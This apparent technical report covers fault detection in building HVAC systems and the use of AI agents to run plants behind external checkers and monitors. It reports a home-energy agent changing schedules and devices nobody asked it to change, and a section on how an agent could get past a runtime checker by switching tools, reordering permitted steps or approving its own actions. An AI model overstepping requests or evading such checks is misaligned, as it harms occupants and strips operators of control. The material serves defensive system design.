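These are simple errors, and running each equation once with numbers from a healthy unit and once with numbers from a faulty one would have exposed most of them. The committee published the equations as text, which nobody can run until a programmer turns them into code. A careful programmer may well have noticed a reversed sign and quietly fixed it in the code. The published specification would still contain the error, so the correct program would fail a test against it.

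### Choosing to miss some faults

The small leak in the fan coil example went undetected because ASHRAE deliberately chose default values that reduce false alarms, "if necessary, at the expense of missing real alarms". It did so because operators who receive too many false alarms stop trusting the system and respond less. ASHRAE says the default values were validated in field trials.

Condition 6 allows a difference of 30 percentage points, so an air handler that should take in 20 percent outdoor air can take in 49 percent all winter without an alarm, and would have to heat well over twice as much cold air as intended. ASHRAE advises owners who want the best energy performance to adjust the default values using measurements from their own plant. For example, an engineer can measure how much a particular fan warms the air and use that figure instead of the default.

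An operator can change every threshold and delay, and the guideline also requires that the operator be able to suppress the alarm for any fault condition on any unit. Suppressing an alarm is reasonable when the repair of a known fault has to wait for a spare part, or when a rule is wrong, as some of the published ones were. But the fault detection clauses don't require the operator to record a reason, and they set no time limit, so an alarm meant to be off for a week can stay off for months.

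An empty alarm list is weak evidence that a plant is healthy unless it comes with the current alarm thresholds and a list of suppressed alarms. If an AI agent runs the plant, its operator should also check whether the agent has permission to change the thresholds or suppress alarms, because with that permission it could turn off an alarm about its own mistakes.

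## How often fault detection is right, and whether alarms lead to repairs

An alarm is useful only if the fault is real and somebody repairs it. Evaluators measure how often fault detection software is right by running it on data from equipment whose condition they already know and counting the mistakes. The result depends on what they treat as a fault and how much data each verdict covers.

### Scoring a fault detector

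*Metrics and Methods to Assess Building Fault Detection and Diagnosis Tools* (Frank, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to define a fault, using the example of an air handler whose cooling valve sticks open while the building needs heat. The fault is the stuck valve under a condition-based definition, the unit heating and cooling the same air under a behavior-based definition, and the unit using more chilled water than expected under an outcome-based definition.

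If the weather then warms up and the building needs cooling, a condition-based evaluation still counts a fault because the valve is still stuck. A behavior-based evaluation doesn't, because the unit has stopped heating. Whether an outcome-based evaluation counts one depends on how much extra chilled water flows.

The choice of definition changes the score even if the software stays the same. Condition-based labels count the most samples as faulty, so the software gets fewer false alarms and more misses, while outcome-based labels have the opposite effect. The six experts whom Frank and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to pick one definition. Frank and colleagues consider the condition-based one the most practical for now, partly because it fits diagnosis best. But Guideline 36's fault equations look for abnormal behavior, so under condition-based labels they are marked down for missing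 broken parts that have no symptoms yet.

A sample is the stretch of data that gets one verdict. It can be a single instant or a fixed period, and most of the experts recommended a day or longer. Suppose software raises a false alarm for one hour on each of ten fault-free days. Its false alarm rate is 100 percent if each sample is a day, but about 4 percent (10 of 240) if each sample is an hour.

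The evaluator then calculates two main rates. The true positive rate is the share of faulty samples that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy samples that do. The report's table of formulas divides false alarms by the number of *faulty* samples, which contradicts its own definition and is almost certainly a misprint. The software may also produce no result, for example because a sensor is missing. Frank and colleagues warn that counting these cases as correctly identified healthy samples makes the software look better than it is.

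### When most alarms are false

Most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose an owner monitors 100 air handlers for 30 days, for a total of 3,000 daily samples. The software detects 90 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of healthy days. The table compares a rare fault with a common one.

| | Fault present on 2% of days | Fault present on 40% of days |
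|---|---|---|
| Faulty days | 60 | 1,200 |
| True alarms | 54 | 1,080 |
| Healthy days | 2,940 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 147 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27% | 92% |

When the fault is rare, a technician who investigates every alarm finds nothing wrong nearly three times out of four. The software is equally accurate in both columns, but a rare fault means many more fault-free days on which it can raise a false alarm.

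The 40 percent column matches the share of air handlers that had a reported fault of any type each day in Crowe and colleagues' data. An alarm that indicates only that a unit has some fault may therefore be fairly reliable, while an alarm for one uncommon fault, such as a stuck damper, may usually be wrong.

### Three algorithms and 75 labeled days

*Building fault detection and diagnostics* (Lin, Kramer and Granderson, 2020) compared two common commercial products with an implementation of the NIST rules from which Guideline 36's equations derive. The data covered 75 days of air handler operation, from test facilities and simulations. The unit had one deliberate fault on 47 of those days, such as a stuck damper, a leaking valve or a biased outdoor temperature sensor, and none on the other 28. The vendors received the sensor data and a description of the equipment and its control sequences,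 but not the fault labels. They ran their products with default thresholds.

| Result | Range across the three algorithms |
|---|---|
| Faulty days with an alarm | 70 to 94% |
| Healthy days with an alarm | 36 to 86% |
| Faulty days with the right cause named | 51 to 66% |
| Faulty days with only wrong causes named | 13 to 21% |

The algorithm that detected the most faults also raised the most false alarms. It raised an alarm on 94 percent of days with a fault and 86 percent of days without one. That amounts to about 44 true alarms and 24 false ones, so 65 percent of its alarms were right. A program that raised an alarm every day without reading any data would have been right 63 percent of the time. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 11 percent of the algorithm's alarms would be right in a building with a fault on one day in ten.

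The scores for naming the cause are also generous, because Lin and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if the true cause appeared anywhere in the software's list. On one day with a leaking heating valve, a commercial product raised three alarms that listed 12 possible causes between them. One of the 12 was a leaking valve, so the diagnosis counted as correct, but a technician would still have had a lot to check.

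The commercial products generally did better than the NIST rules. But Lin and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration of the scoring method, and 28 healthy days are too few to rank products. An installer might also get far fewer false alarms by tuning the thresholds to the building.

Researchers have since published more labeled data. *LBNL Fault Detection and Diagnostics Datasets* (Granderson, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers seven kinds of equipment, including chiller plants and fan coil units, with data from simulations, laboratories and real buildings. Each data set contains faults of different severity and a fault-free case. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), a paper on describing such faults in machine-readable form, cites another labeled data set, published in 2026, for air handlers. These collections make it easier to compare algorithms, but their makers choose how many faults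 to include, so an owner who wants to know how many alarms will be right has to combine the published rates with an estimate of how common faults are in their own buildings.

### How a good controller hides a fault

Some faults cause no alarm because the controller compensates for them. *Results from Simulation and Laboratory Testing of Air Handling Unit* (Castro, Schein and colleagues, 2003) describes tests of the NIST rules on two identical air handlers in an Iowa laboratory. The researchers introduced three faults: a supply air sensor that read too high, a return air damper stuck open, and a leaking heating valve.

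In winter, the rules raised alarms in all ten daily tests with a fault and in none of the 16 without one. In summer, they raised an alarm for only one hour across six faulty days. That alarm was probably false, because it indicated too little outdoor air and the airflow measurements showed otherwise.

The leaking valve is hard to detect from temperatures because the controller compensates for it. Suppose the mixed air is at 25 °C on a summer day and the supply air setpoint is 13 °C. The cooling coil normally has to cool the air by 12 °C. If hot water leaks into the heating coil and first warms the air by 3 °C, the controller opens the chilled water valve further until the cooling coil removes 15 °C and the supply air is still at 13 °C. The owner pays for 25 percent more cooling and for the wasted heat, but every temperature that the rules examine looks normal.

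A biased supply air sensor can be even harder to notice. If it reads 2.8 °C too high, the controller cools the air to 10.2 °C while the record shows the intended 13 °C. Terminal units may then have to reheat the air. In winter, the rules caught this fault because the unit was using free cooling with both coils off. Based on the healthy unit next to it, the supply air should have been about 2.5 °C warmer than the mixed air, but it appeared to be 5 °C warmer.

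Castro and colleagues also simulated faults in three seasons. According to their results table, the rules detected 18 of the 20 air handler faults in at least one season, but only six in all three. In summer, the rules missed a heating valve with a 10 percent leak. With a 25 percent leak, the cooling valve opened fully and the supply air still became too warm, which triggered an alarm. A unit with more spare cooling capacity would have offset the heat from a larger leak without triggering an alarm.

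A controller that holds temperatures very well, whether a conventional program or an AI agent, can delay the discovery of a failing part, because it compensates for the fault by making the equipment work harder. If a valve leaks, a temperature sensor between the heating and cooling coils would reveal it directly. Without that sensor, software can compare the chilled water valve's position with the position a model predicts for that weather, or an engineer can close both valves for a few minutes and see whether the air still changes temperature.

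### Eight sites and their maintenance staff

NIST then had the rules built into commercial controllers at eight sites, including offices, college buildings and a museum. *Results from Field Testing of Embedded Air Handling Unit* (Schein, 2006) describes 33 faults found by the rules for air handlers and a companion method for terminal units. Maintenance staff investigated the causes, so the examples show what happened after an alarm. They can't be used to estimate what share of all faults the software caught, because Schein chose them as representative examples.

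Staff made many simple repairs, such as recalibrating a sensor, replacing a bent damper shaft and reattaching a loose tube. At one site, outdoor air entered through a chamber that was 5 to 10 °C warmer than the air outside, and the owner started a project to ventilate the chamber. At another, the cooling valve and outdoor damper opened together on both air handlers. The same fault on two units suggested a programming error, and a review of the code confirmed it.

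In other cases the alarm was correct but the obvious response would have been wrong. One unit took in less outdoor air than its control sequence required because an operator had deliberately overridden the damper, since the unit was too small to handle the full amount in some weather. At another site, the supply air became too cold late in the day. The software listed bad tuning and bad logic as possible causes, but staff found that it was neither. The building needed little cooling by then, so total airflow was low, but the toilet exhaust fans kept drawing in the same amount of outdoor air.

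Schein's thresholds, like Guideline 36's defaults, are set to limit false alarms, even if that means missing some faults. A rule generally had to stay true for an hour before it raised an alarm. At one site, the maintenance system automatically turned each alarm into a work order. Schein notes that work orders are more visible and persistent than entries in an alarm list, so a false work order does more harm.

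### What users save and spend

Lin and colleagues also collected energy and cost data from organizations that use fault detection software. In 26 organizations with 550 buildings, the median energy saving since installation was 8 percent, and savings ranged from −1 to 31 percent. Not all of the savings came from the software, because many owners were also replacing equipment or running other energy programs. The researchers also could not adjust for changes in occupancy.

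Twenty-seven organizations reported their costs:

| | Median cost per building |
|---|---|
| Installation | $12,500 |
| Software, per year | $4,000 |
| Labor, per year | $15,000 |

The labor covers reviewing the results, choosing improvements and carrying them out. It costs almost four times as much as the software, so a product that halves its false alarms could be worth a much higher license fee. Even so, 21 of the 26 organizations saved more per square foot each year than the median cost of software and labor combined.

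The most common improvements in the survey included better equipment schedules, less simultaneous heating and cooling, and changes to setpoints. This is decent evidence that users act on some of what the software finds. The survey didn't measure how many alarms led to improvements, so it can't show how many alarms people ignored.

### Software that corrects the fault itself

Ordinary fault detection tools only read data, so a person has to make the correction. Pritoni, Lin and colleagues (2022) note in *From fault-detection to automated fault correction* that this often leads to delay or no action. They gave two commercial tools permission to write to the building automation system and tested seven correction routines in four buildings in Berkeley, Vancouver and Atlanta, with 225 pieces of equipment.

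| Problem | What the software changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment runs at the wrong hours | Schedule | Once |
| Operator forgot to release an override | Override | Once |
| Rooms are heated or cooled more than necessary | Room temperature setpoint | Once |
| Valve or damper keeps swinging back and forth | Tuning parameters | Once, after testing the equipment's response |
| One zone constantly requests heating or cooling | Number of requests the air handler ignores | Continuously |
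| Duct pressure setpoint is inefficient | Pressure setpoint | Continuously |
| Supply air setpoint is inefficient | Temperature setpoint | Continuously |

Pritoni and colleagues report that the routines corrected faults and improved the operation of the equipment. But the test procedure deliberately separated correction from detection. Testers could use a natural fault, create one, or assume that one was present. A success therefore means that the software could write a suitable value and the equipment responded properly. The tests didn't measure how often the software would "correct" a healthy unit after a false alarm, which matters given the false positive rates in the three-algorithm trial.

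None of the seven routines can repair a broken part, either. A zone that constantly requests cooling may have a leaking reheat valve. If the software ignores its requests, the air handler no longer has to overcool the other rooms, which saves energy, but the valve still leaks and that room may stay too warm. The correction may even make a repair less likely, because the fault no longer affects the rest of the building. A tool that suppresses requests should keep the alarm for that zone open until a technician has inspected the zone.

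People also had to prepare the systems at the Berkeley sites. Each point that the software could write to needed its own configuration, and the team modified the building controls to keep working if the connection to the tool failed. The continuous routines might need an operator's approval at the start, but not for each later change.

Overrides need human judgment as well. *Can We Fix It Automatically?* gives manual overrides and biased sensors as examples of faults that software can correct without maintenance staff. Software can correct a forgotten override, but the damper override that Schein describes was deliberate, and releasing it would have given the undersized unit more outdoor air than it could handle. Software could tell forgotten overrides from deliberate ones if operators had to enter a reason and an end date for each.

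Berkeley Lab (2022) was already using three kinds of correction on its own campus: optimizing air handler setpoints, ignoring invalid zone requests, and tuning control loops. *Market Barriers and Drivers for the Next Generation Fault Detection* describes the technology as proven in the field but still early in deployment.

### Language models as diagnosticians

A language model could help find the cause of a fault, the step that the trial's algorithms did worst. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano ten days of hourly data from a simulated cooling system with refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters, sometimes at once. The models first had to decide whether the latest hour was abnormal. The researchers compared them with a simple statistical rule that flagged readings outside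 their normal range.

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults detected. Both models scored 0.84 and the simple rule scored 0.85. These scores mean very little, because about 73 percent of the hours were abnormal, and a program that always answered "abnormal" would also have scored about 0.84. The simple rule detected every abnormal hour, but its accuracy and the share of its alarms that were right were both 73 percent, which is possible only if it flagged almost every hour.

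Naming the fault was a better test. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.59 when prompted separately about each fault, and GPT-4.1-nano reached 0.44. The simple rule scored zero because it never identified a fault correctly. With separate prompts, GPT-4o found about 94 percent of the faults, but fewer than half of its positive answers were right, so technicians acting on its answers would have looked for many faults that didn't exist.

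Feedback didn't help much either. When Lee and colleagues showed the models their earlier answers alongside the correct ones, most configurations got worse and kept reporting faults during a long healthy period. One version of GPT-4o recovered but then missed the next real fault. Both models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably score higher. A new test should include many more healthy hours, or a model that always raises an alarm will again score well.

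Lu, Struck and colleagues used a language model to supply engineering knowledge rather than to read sensor data. They asked GPT-5 and four engineers how strongly various symptoms point to 11 common air handler faults. They turned each set of answers into a Bayesian network, which calculates the most probable fault from the symptoms present. The network based on GPT-5's answers diagnosed 10 of 15 cases correctly, while the engineers' networks diagnosed between 2 and 10 correctly.

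Fifteen cases are few, but the engineers' results varied widely, and a model that matches the best engineer could save a lot of work. Numerical details were harder for models to get right. In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, wrote the code for a whole network. The relationships between faults and symptoms were mostly sensible, but the network identified only one fault correctly in experimental data, mainly because the model had chosen poor thresholds for the symptoms and made some things up. Better models also can't supply missing measurements, and most of the 18 air handlers that Lu and colleagues examined at a Dutch service company lacked the set of sensors that engineering bodies recommend.

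Other studies report promising results on narrow tests. *Advancing Building Autonomy with LLM-Based Fault Detection and Preventive Maintenance* found that a language model classified faults better than conventional anomaly detection on simulated data from heating and cooling, electrical systems and elevators. *Leveraging Generative AI and Semantic Data for Improved Operation* (2025) connected GPT-4o to live data and a semantic model of a laboratory building in Trondheim, Norway. It reports accurate alerts with fewer false alarms, but tested the system mainly on one room.

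*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, found that six of nine papers on fault diagnosis used past data from real buildings, two used laboratory or user tests, and only one relied on simulation alone. Past data contain the noise and missing readings of a real plant, but they can't show whether a technician who followed the model's advice would have found the fault, because nobody inspected the equipment in response to that advice.

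## AI agents in plant operation and the checks placed on their actions

An agent that diagnoses faults leaves the repair to a technician. If it can also write setpoints or operate equipment, its mistakes affect the plant directly, so the owner needs a way to stop a bad command before the equipment carries it out.

### What agents do in plants today

In published research, language models mostly advise. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a September 2026 review of 66 studies, distinguishes four levels of responsibility:

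1. The model makes a recommendation, and an operator decides and acts.
2. The model writes something, such as code or a list of parameters, and a person reviews it before use.
3. The model issues low-stakes commands, such as comfort setpoints, that take effect immediately.
4. The model issues commands that affect safety, such as shutting down a boiler, without human oversight.

None of the studies reached the fourth level. Four reached the third, but none of those four ran in a working building.

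Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulations and one used past data from a commercial system. The other two describe the same experiment, in which a language model chose the heating and cooling setpoints of a real office from heat maps of the room, sensor readings and occupants' comments. The experiment ran for about seven and a half weeks in two periods, and the version that relied on the language model alone cut energy use by 47.9 percent. The saving is so large that much of it may have come from replacing wasteful settings. The review describes the experiment both as closed-loop control and as having a human in the loop, so it is unclear whether anyone could have stopped a bad setpoint before it took effect.

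The label "field study" can mislead too. One team called its tests on a hospital's chillers a field study, but the review found that the team had run the model in a simulation calibrated to the plant. In the simulation, the model saved 1.9 percent more energy than an expert's policy.

These studies most often used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The review stops at March 2026, and journals lag behind practice, so companies may well be running newer agents that no paper describes.

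Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, has a longer history in control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes four places where such a program can attach to a plant.

| Role | What the learned program writes | What conventional control still does |
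|---|---|---|
| Tuner | Gains of an existing control loop | Moves the valves and dampers |
| Replacement | Valve, damper and fan commands | Usually enforces limits |
| Hybrid | Targets planned with a model of the building | Follows the targets |
| Supervisor | Setpoints and schedules | Everything below the setpoint |

A tuner never writes to a setpoint or a valve, but a bad gain can still make the valve swing back and forth. An owner who lists the points an agent may write to should therefore include the tuning parameters.

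Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that few studies show full-scale deployment in real buildings with commercial hardware. Reported savings from learned controllers range from 5–12 percent of heating energy in one study to 20–70 percent of energy cost in another. These figures are measured against different baselines and mix simulations with field tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

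In the best-known industrial case, Google and DeepMind reported in August 2018 that DeepMind's neural networks were directly controlling the cooling in Google's data centers, under operators' supervision. An earlier version had only recommended settings to operators. Every five minutes, the new version read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of many combinations of settings, and picked the best one within its safety limits. The data center's own control system checked each choice before carrying it out, and operators could return to the conventional rules at any time. The reported savings averaged about 30 percent. In 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical producer JSR reported that a reinforcement learning program had controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Both accounts come from the companies involved, and neither system was a language model.

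Numerical programs have therefore run real plants under supervision, while the published field evidence for language models that choose setpoints comes from one office.

### 120 requests to a home energy agent

*Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) tested an agent based on GPT-4o with data from four real homes in Texas and New York. The agent received 120 requests per home, from "How much energy did I use last month?" to "Turn off all kitchen appliances". The appliances were simulated, so a successful command only changed an entry in a file. A correct response scored 1 and a partly correct one scored 0.5.

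| Type of request | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 98% | 13 s |
| Remembering preferences | 97% | 12 s |
| Device status and control | 86% | 19 s |
| Energy analysis | 77% | 27 s |
| Schedules and automation | 74% | 14 s |
| Costs | 49% | 49 s |

The half marks inflate the cost score, since only 21 of the 80 responses about costs were fully correct. The scheduling score is probably too low because the simulated interface sometimes returned incomplete schedules.

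Before issuing a command, the agent had to look up which devices existed and what state they were in. This worked well. When a user asked for a kettle that was offline, the agent detected this and suggested checking the network.

The agent also did things nobody had asked for. When one user asked it to recommend an energy-saving schedule, it also changed the devices' schedules. Another user wanted the television to turn off when the room was empty, but the home had no television, so the agent scheduled changes to the lights and the air conditioning instead. He and Jazizadeh call the second case "notable adaptability". In a plant, unrequested changes like these would be faults, because an operator who asks a question doesn't expect the equipment to change.

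Limits on values would not have stopped either action, because the new schedules were valid. A simple remedy is to give the agent read-only access while it answers a question, and write access only after someone asks for a change.

### From a proposed action to a moving valve

The usual arrangement puts a separate program between the agent and the controller:

1. The agent reads the plant's data and proposes an action, such as a new setpoint for one air handler.
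2. The checking program looks up whether the agent may write to that point, then tests the value against limits and interlocks. It takes its own readings from the plant, because the agent's may be old or wrong.
3. If the action passes, the program writes the value and the conventional controller moves the valves and dampers. If it fails, the program refuses it or substitutes the nearest permitted value.
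4. If the agent stops responding or an operator intervenes, the controller returns to its standard sequence.
5. Monitors compare the plant's behavior with rules such as Guideline 36's fault conditions, and record what happened.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* recommends a similar minimum package for any use of a language model, which includes fixed safety limits outside the model, a fallback that works when the model is unavailable, and a log of prompts, outputs and overrides. It found no formal layer of this kind between the model and the equipment in the control prototypes it reviewed.

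Learned controllers have more often had a check on their actions. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues observe that a learned program rarely replaces all of the conventional controller. In one energy storage system, a low-level controller adjusts the learned program's requests to keep the equipment within its limits, but the program got too little feedback about those limits during training, so its designers had to add penalties to the reward.

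Silent corrections can mislead an agent in daily operation. If the agent requests air at 13 °C and the checking program sets 15 °C without telling it, the agent may conclude that 13 °C air leaves the rooms too warm and request even colder air. The checking program should report every refusal or change to the agent, with the reason.

### Lowering a supply air setpoint

Suppose that on a mild, damp afternoon several rooms are too warm. The agent asks to lower the supply air setpoint from 16 to 13 °C. Outdoor air is at 14 °C, the air handler is in free cooling, and the chilled water plant is shut down for maintenance. The rooms are at 23 °C and 57 percent relative humidity, so the dew point is about 14 °C. Moisture in the room air condenses on any surface colder than that, such as a metal air outlet.

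The table shows four invented rules and what they would do with the agent's request and with a more modest one.

| Rule | 13 °C | 15 °C |
|---|---|---|
| **Range:** between 12 and 18 °C | Pass | Pass |
| **Rate:** a change of at most 1 °C in ten minutes | Fail | Pass |
| **Operating state:** without chilled water, no colder than the outdoor air plus 1 °C for the fan's heat | Fail | Pass |
| **Humidity:** no colder than the dew point of the room air | Fail | Pass |

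A range check alone would have accepted 13 °C. The air handler could not have supplied air that cold, because the fan warms 14 °C outdoor air to 15 °C. The outdoor damper would have opened fully, and the cooling valve would have opened even though the coil had no cold water in it. If the chilled water had then come back on, the outlets might have started dripping.

The checking program returns the three reasons, and the agent requests 15 °C. The controller writes that value and opens the damper further, and a monitor checks whether the supply air arrives at about 15 °C. Ten minutes later the agent may request another degree. The operating state rule would block that request even though the rate rule would allow it.

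The humidity rule is the hardest to get right. Colder supply air also removes moisture from the building if chilled water is available, so a rule that prevents dripping by blocking colder air may also stop the rooms from drying. An engineer might allow colder air in small steps once the dew point starts to fall. The rule also depends on humidity sensors, which many buildings don't have in every room.

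### Rules in the instructions and rules outside them

An owner could instead write the same four rules into the agent's instructions. This takes almost no effort, and the instructions can also include preferences that are hard to express as a formula, such as avoiding changes during an important meeting. However, the agent might not follow the instructions.

He and Jazizadeh incidentally measured how often an agent followed an instruction. Their agent was told to begin by classifying each request, but it did so in only about 60 percent of its responses, and in 13 percent for requests about remembered preferences. Skipping this step was usually harmless because the agent could answer many simple requests without it. If the step had been to check the dew point, skipping it on a request that looked easy could have caused damage. Newer models follow instructions better than GPT-4o, but that doesn't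 guarantee they will perform a required step every time.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* concludes that prompts alone can't enforce limits on comfort, setpoints or equipment capacity. Training alone can't enforce these limits either. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues explain that a penalty in the reward makes violations less frequent but gives no firm guarantee for any single decision. Some of their evidence comes from power grids rather than buildings, but the reasoning applies to both.

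A small external program can give that guarantee, because engineers can use model checking to prove that it enforces its limits. It is sensible to use both the program and instructions to the agent. The program enforces the rules against actions that could damage the plant or harm people, and the instructions repeat those rules so that the agent wastes less time on proposals the program will reject.

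### Actions that are safe singly and harmful together

On a cold night, an agent might shut down the boiler because no room needs heat, then open the outdoor damper an hour later to flush the building with fresh air. Each action is reasonable by itself, but together they send freezing air over a coil with no hot water.

A check that looks only at the requested value would accept both requests. The checking program must also check whether the boiler is off when the agent asks to move the damper, and whether the damper is open when the agent asks to shut down the boiler, because the agent may make these requests in either order.

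*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for the actions an AI agent proposes. The checker applies each proposed action to a copy of its model of the world, tests the result against rules about place, timing and the meaning of text, and carries out the action only if the result follows the rules. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested it in simulations of medical evacuation, military supply and the handling of personal data, but not on plants.

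The researchers used nine harmful and nine harmless sequences of actions in each of the two military settings. A simpler checker that judged each action alone missed 67 percent of the harmful sequences and refused at least one action in 33 percent of the harmless ones. The full checker made no mistakes, but the researchers had designed the sequences around their own rules, which makes a perfect score easier to get. After they fixed a defect that had made the full checker refuse all 33 legitimate examples of one kind, it also made no mistakes on 400 randomly varied scenarios in each setting.

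They also tested the checker in 400 simulated missions, in which a scripted planner that didn't know the rules tried to deliver a casualty's record to a medical facility. Without the checker, the planner always delivered the record but broke a rule in 77 percent of the missions. With the checker, it never broke a rule but delivered the record in only 85 percent. In the other 60 missions, it could not reach any permitted facility. A plant owner should expect similar failures, because sometimes no permitted action will cool the room.

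The copy is harder to build for a plant. The result of sending a file to another computer is certain, but the temperature an hour after a program opens a damper depends on the weather, the equipment and the people in the building. A copy can reliably track whether the boiler is on, so it would catch the frozen coil, but it is much less reliable for predicting whether the rooms will be damp by evening.

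A checker also needs a rule for handling missing data. This checker treats any statement about an object's location as false if no location is recorded. The same convention could be dangerous in a plant. Suppose a humidity sensor fails, so the checker has no dew point. Under the rule "refuse if the supply air is below the dew point", the condition counts as false and the checker allows the setpoint. Under the rule "allow only if the supply air is above the dew point", the checker refuses the setpoint for the same reason, even though the two rules look equivalent.

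### Ways around the check

Kekatos and colleagues then looked for gaps in their own checker. Three of the tools that could place records never triggered the rule about where records may go, so an agent could reach a forbidden result by switching tools. It could also reach one by taking permitted steps in a different order. Some actions required approval, but the agent could issue that approval itself.

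The rules themselves were correct. The researchers fixed the gaps by testing every tool that could produce the forbidden result and accepting approvals only from someone other than the agent.

An agent can warm a building's supply air by changing the setpoint, overriding the heating valve, editing the schedule or altering a loop's gains. A limit on the setpoint does not restrict the other three. For each effect that matters, an engineer should list every point that can produce it and test each one during commissioning.

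### What a monitor can see in the record

A monitor can also check an agent's actions against its history. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote their rules in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that one rule can cover every zone or device, and "metric" means that it can include time limits. One of their building rules describes this violation:

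compressor_start(z) AND NOT (ONCE[0,3] damper_open(z))

One building rule applies when a zone's compressor starts and no damper in that zone has opened in the past three hours. The researchers tested this rule and two others on a log they had written. MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, found all six violations and raised no alarm about the seven permitted actions. In one violation, the damper had opened four hours before the compressor started.

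The compressor rule is precise but misses its purpose, because it checks whether the damper opened recently rather than whether it is open now. It allows the compressor to start if the damper opened two hours ago and closed an hour later, yet it reports a violation if the damper opened this morning and has stayed open. The same logic can express "has opened and has not closed since", and the researchers' rule about maintenance mode uses that form. Even then, the log may contain only the command sent to the damper, so a damper stuck shut could appear to be open.

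Most of the study used existing records of agents at work, mainly on office tasks such as email, banking and travel. In many of these runs, someone had tried to steer the agent into doing harm. Five general rules required approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting data, making a payment or operating a device.

| Collection of records | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
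| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC | 71.8% | None included |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

For AgentDojo, a run counts as harmful if the attack succeeded. False alarms on 29 percent of harmless runs are too many for automatic blocking. If one run in 100 were harmful, 1,000 runs would produce about 7 correct alarms and 290 false ones. Kekatos and colleagues recommend these general rules only for choosing which runs a person should review.

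Most of the false alarms came from gaps in the records. AgentDojo contained no approvals in 6,899 runs, and STAC had them in only 6 of 483. Without recorded approvals, a rule that requires an earlier approval flags every risky action, and a list of keywords would have given the same result. None of the three collections recorded the time of each action, so rules with time limits could not run on them. In about 29 percent of the STAC cases, the harm lay in what a text said, which rules about the order of actions can't detect.

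In τ-bench, another collection, agents talk to a simulated customer and must ask before changing anything. In 52.5 percent of those runs, an approval came before the change. Better records would help, and the researchers propose recording 12 facts about every action, including its time, who took it, which approval it relied on, and the state before and after. Building automation systems already record times for most of their data but are less likely to record who approved a change, as forgotten overrides show.

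More information also allows more specific rules. A rule that flagged only payments to recipients missing from the account's earlier records cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44 to 24 percent, but detection also fell, from 79 to 70 percent. The monitor could not tell genuine account records from text that someone else had inserted, and such text could make an unknown recipient look familiar in 94 percent of the flagged cases. Trusting only the answers to lookups that the agent had actually made prevented this without reducing detection or adding false alarms. In a plant, a monitor should likewise take temperatures from the control network rather than from the agent's reports.

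### Delays and untested fallbacks

Checking an action takes far less time than choosing one with a language model. The three-part checker took a few millionths of a second per action, while *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* cites about two seconds per decision for one chiller controller. Two seconds is fine for equipment that changes over minutes but too slow for a fast damper loop. The home energy agent averaged 23 seconds, and two responses took more than ten minutes.

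An occasional long delay in the agent's response is worse than a steady short one, because the plant keeps following the last setpoint. If a cold front arrives during a ten-minute delay, the plant continues to use a setpoint chosen for mild weather. Each value the agent writes should therefore expire after a set time, and the controller should then return to its standard sequence unless the agent has renewed the value.

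That return can also cause problems. Suppose the agent has held the duct pressure setpoint at 60 pascals and then fails on a hot afternoon, when the rooms need 200. If trim and respond continues from 60 with Guideline 36's default values, it can add at most 20 pascals every two minutes, so it needs about 14 minutes to reach 200. If it restarts from 120, the fan speeds up abruptly. A control loop that kept accumulating error while the agent held the valve may open that valve fully as soon as the loop takes over.

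The agent may also leave the plant in a condition that the standard sequence would never have produced, such as a building cooled far below its normal temperature before dawn. If the agent failed because of a sensor or network failure, the fallback may depend on the same sensor or network.

When an agent works well, the standard control sequence it falls back on hardly ever runs, so faults in that sequence are harder to find. A contractor may have tested the sequence when the building opened, but someone may since have moved a sensor, changed the schedule or left an override in place. To check it, the owner can switch the agent off, first on a mild day and then in hot and cold weather, and record the handover. A replay test of that record shows whether the sequence still matches its specification.

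The operator is the last fallback. Operators who rarely run a plant by hand get worse at it, so these tests should sometimes include a period of manual control.

### Government guidance

Government agencies advise caution about using language models near machinery. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment. The guidance covers AI agents, and the agencies ask owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

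The guidance also describes where AI typically sits in a plant. Predictive models work close to the equipment, for example to spot anomalies, while language models are mostly in business systems, perhaps using data exported from the plant. A small model on a local controller may balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. In the examples at the supervisory levels, AI alerts or advises operators. An agent that writes setpoints goes beyond these examples, although the guidance doesn't forbid it.

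Several of the listed risks apply to an air handler. A model can lose accuracy when the plant changes, false alarms can distract operators, and operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment without it. CISA also warns that regulators may require a record of how an AI system reached its decisions, which may be hard to produce. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) told its members that the guidance can inform their use of AI in energy control, heating and cooling, and life-safety systems.

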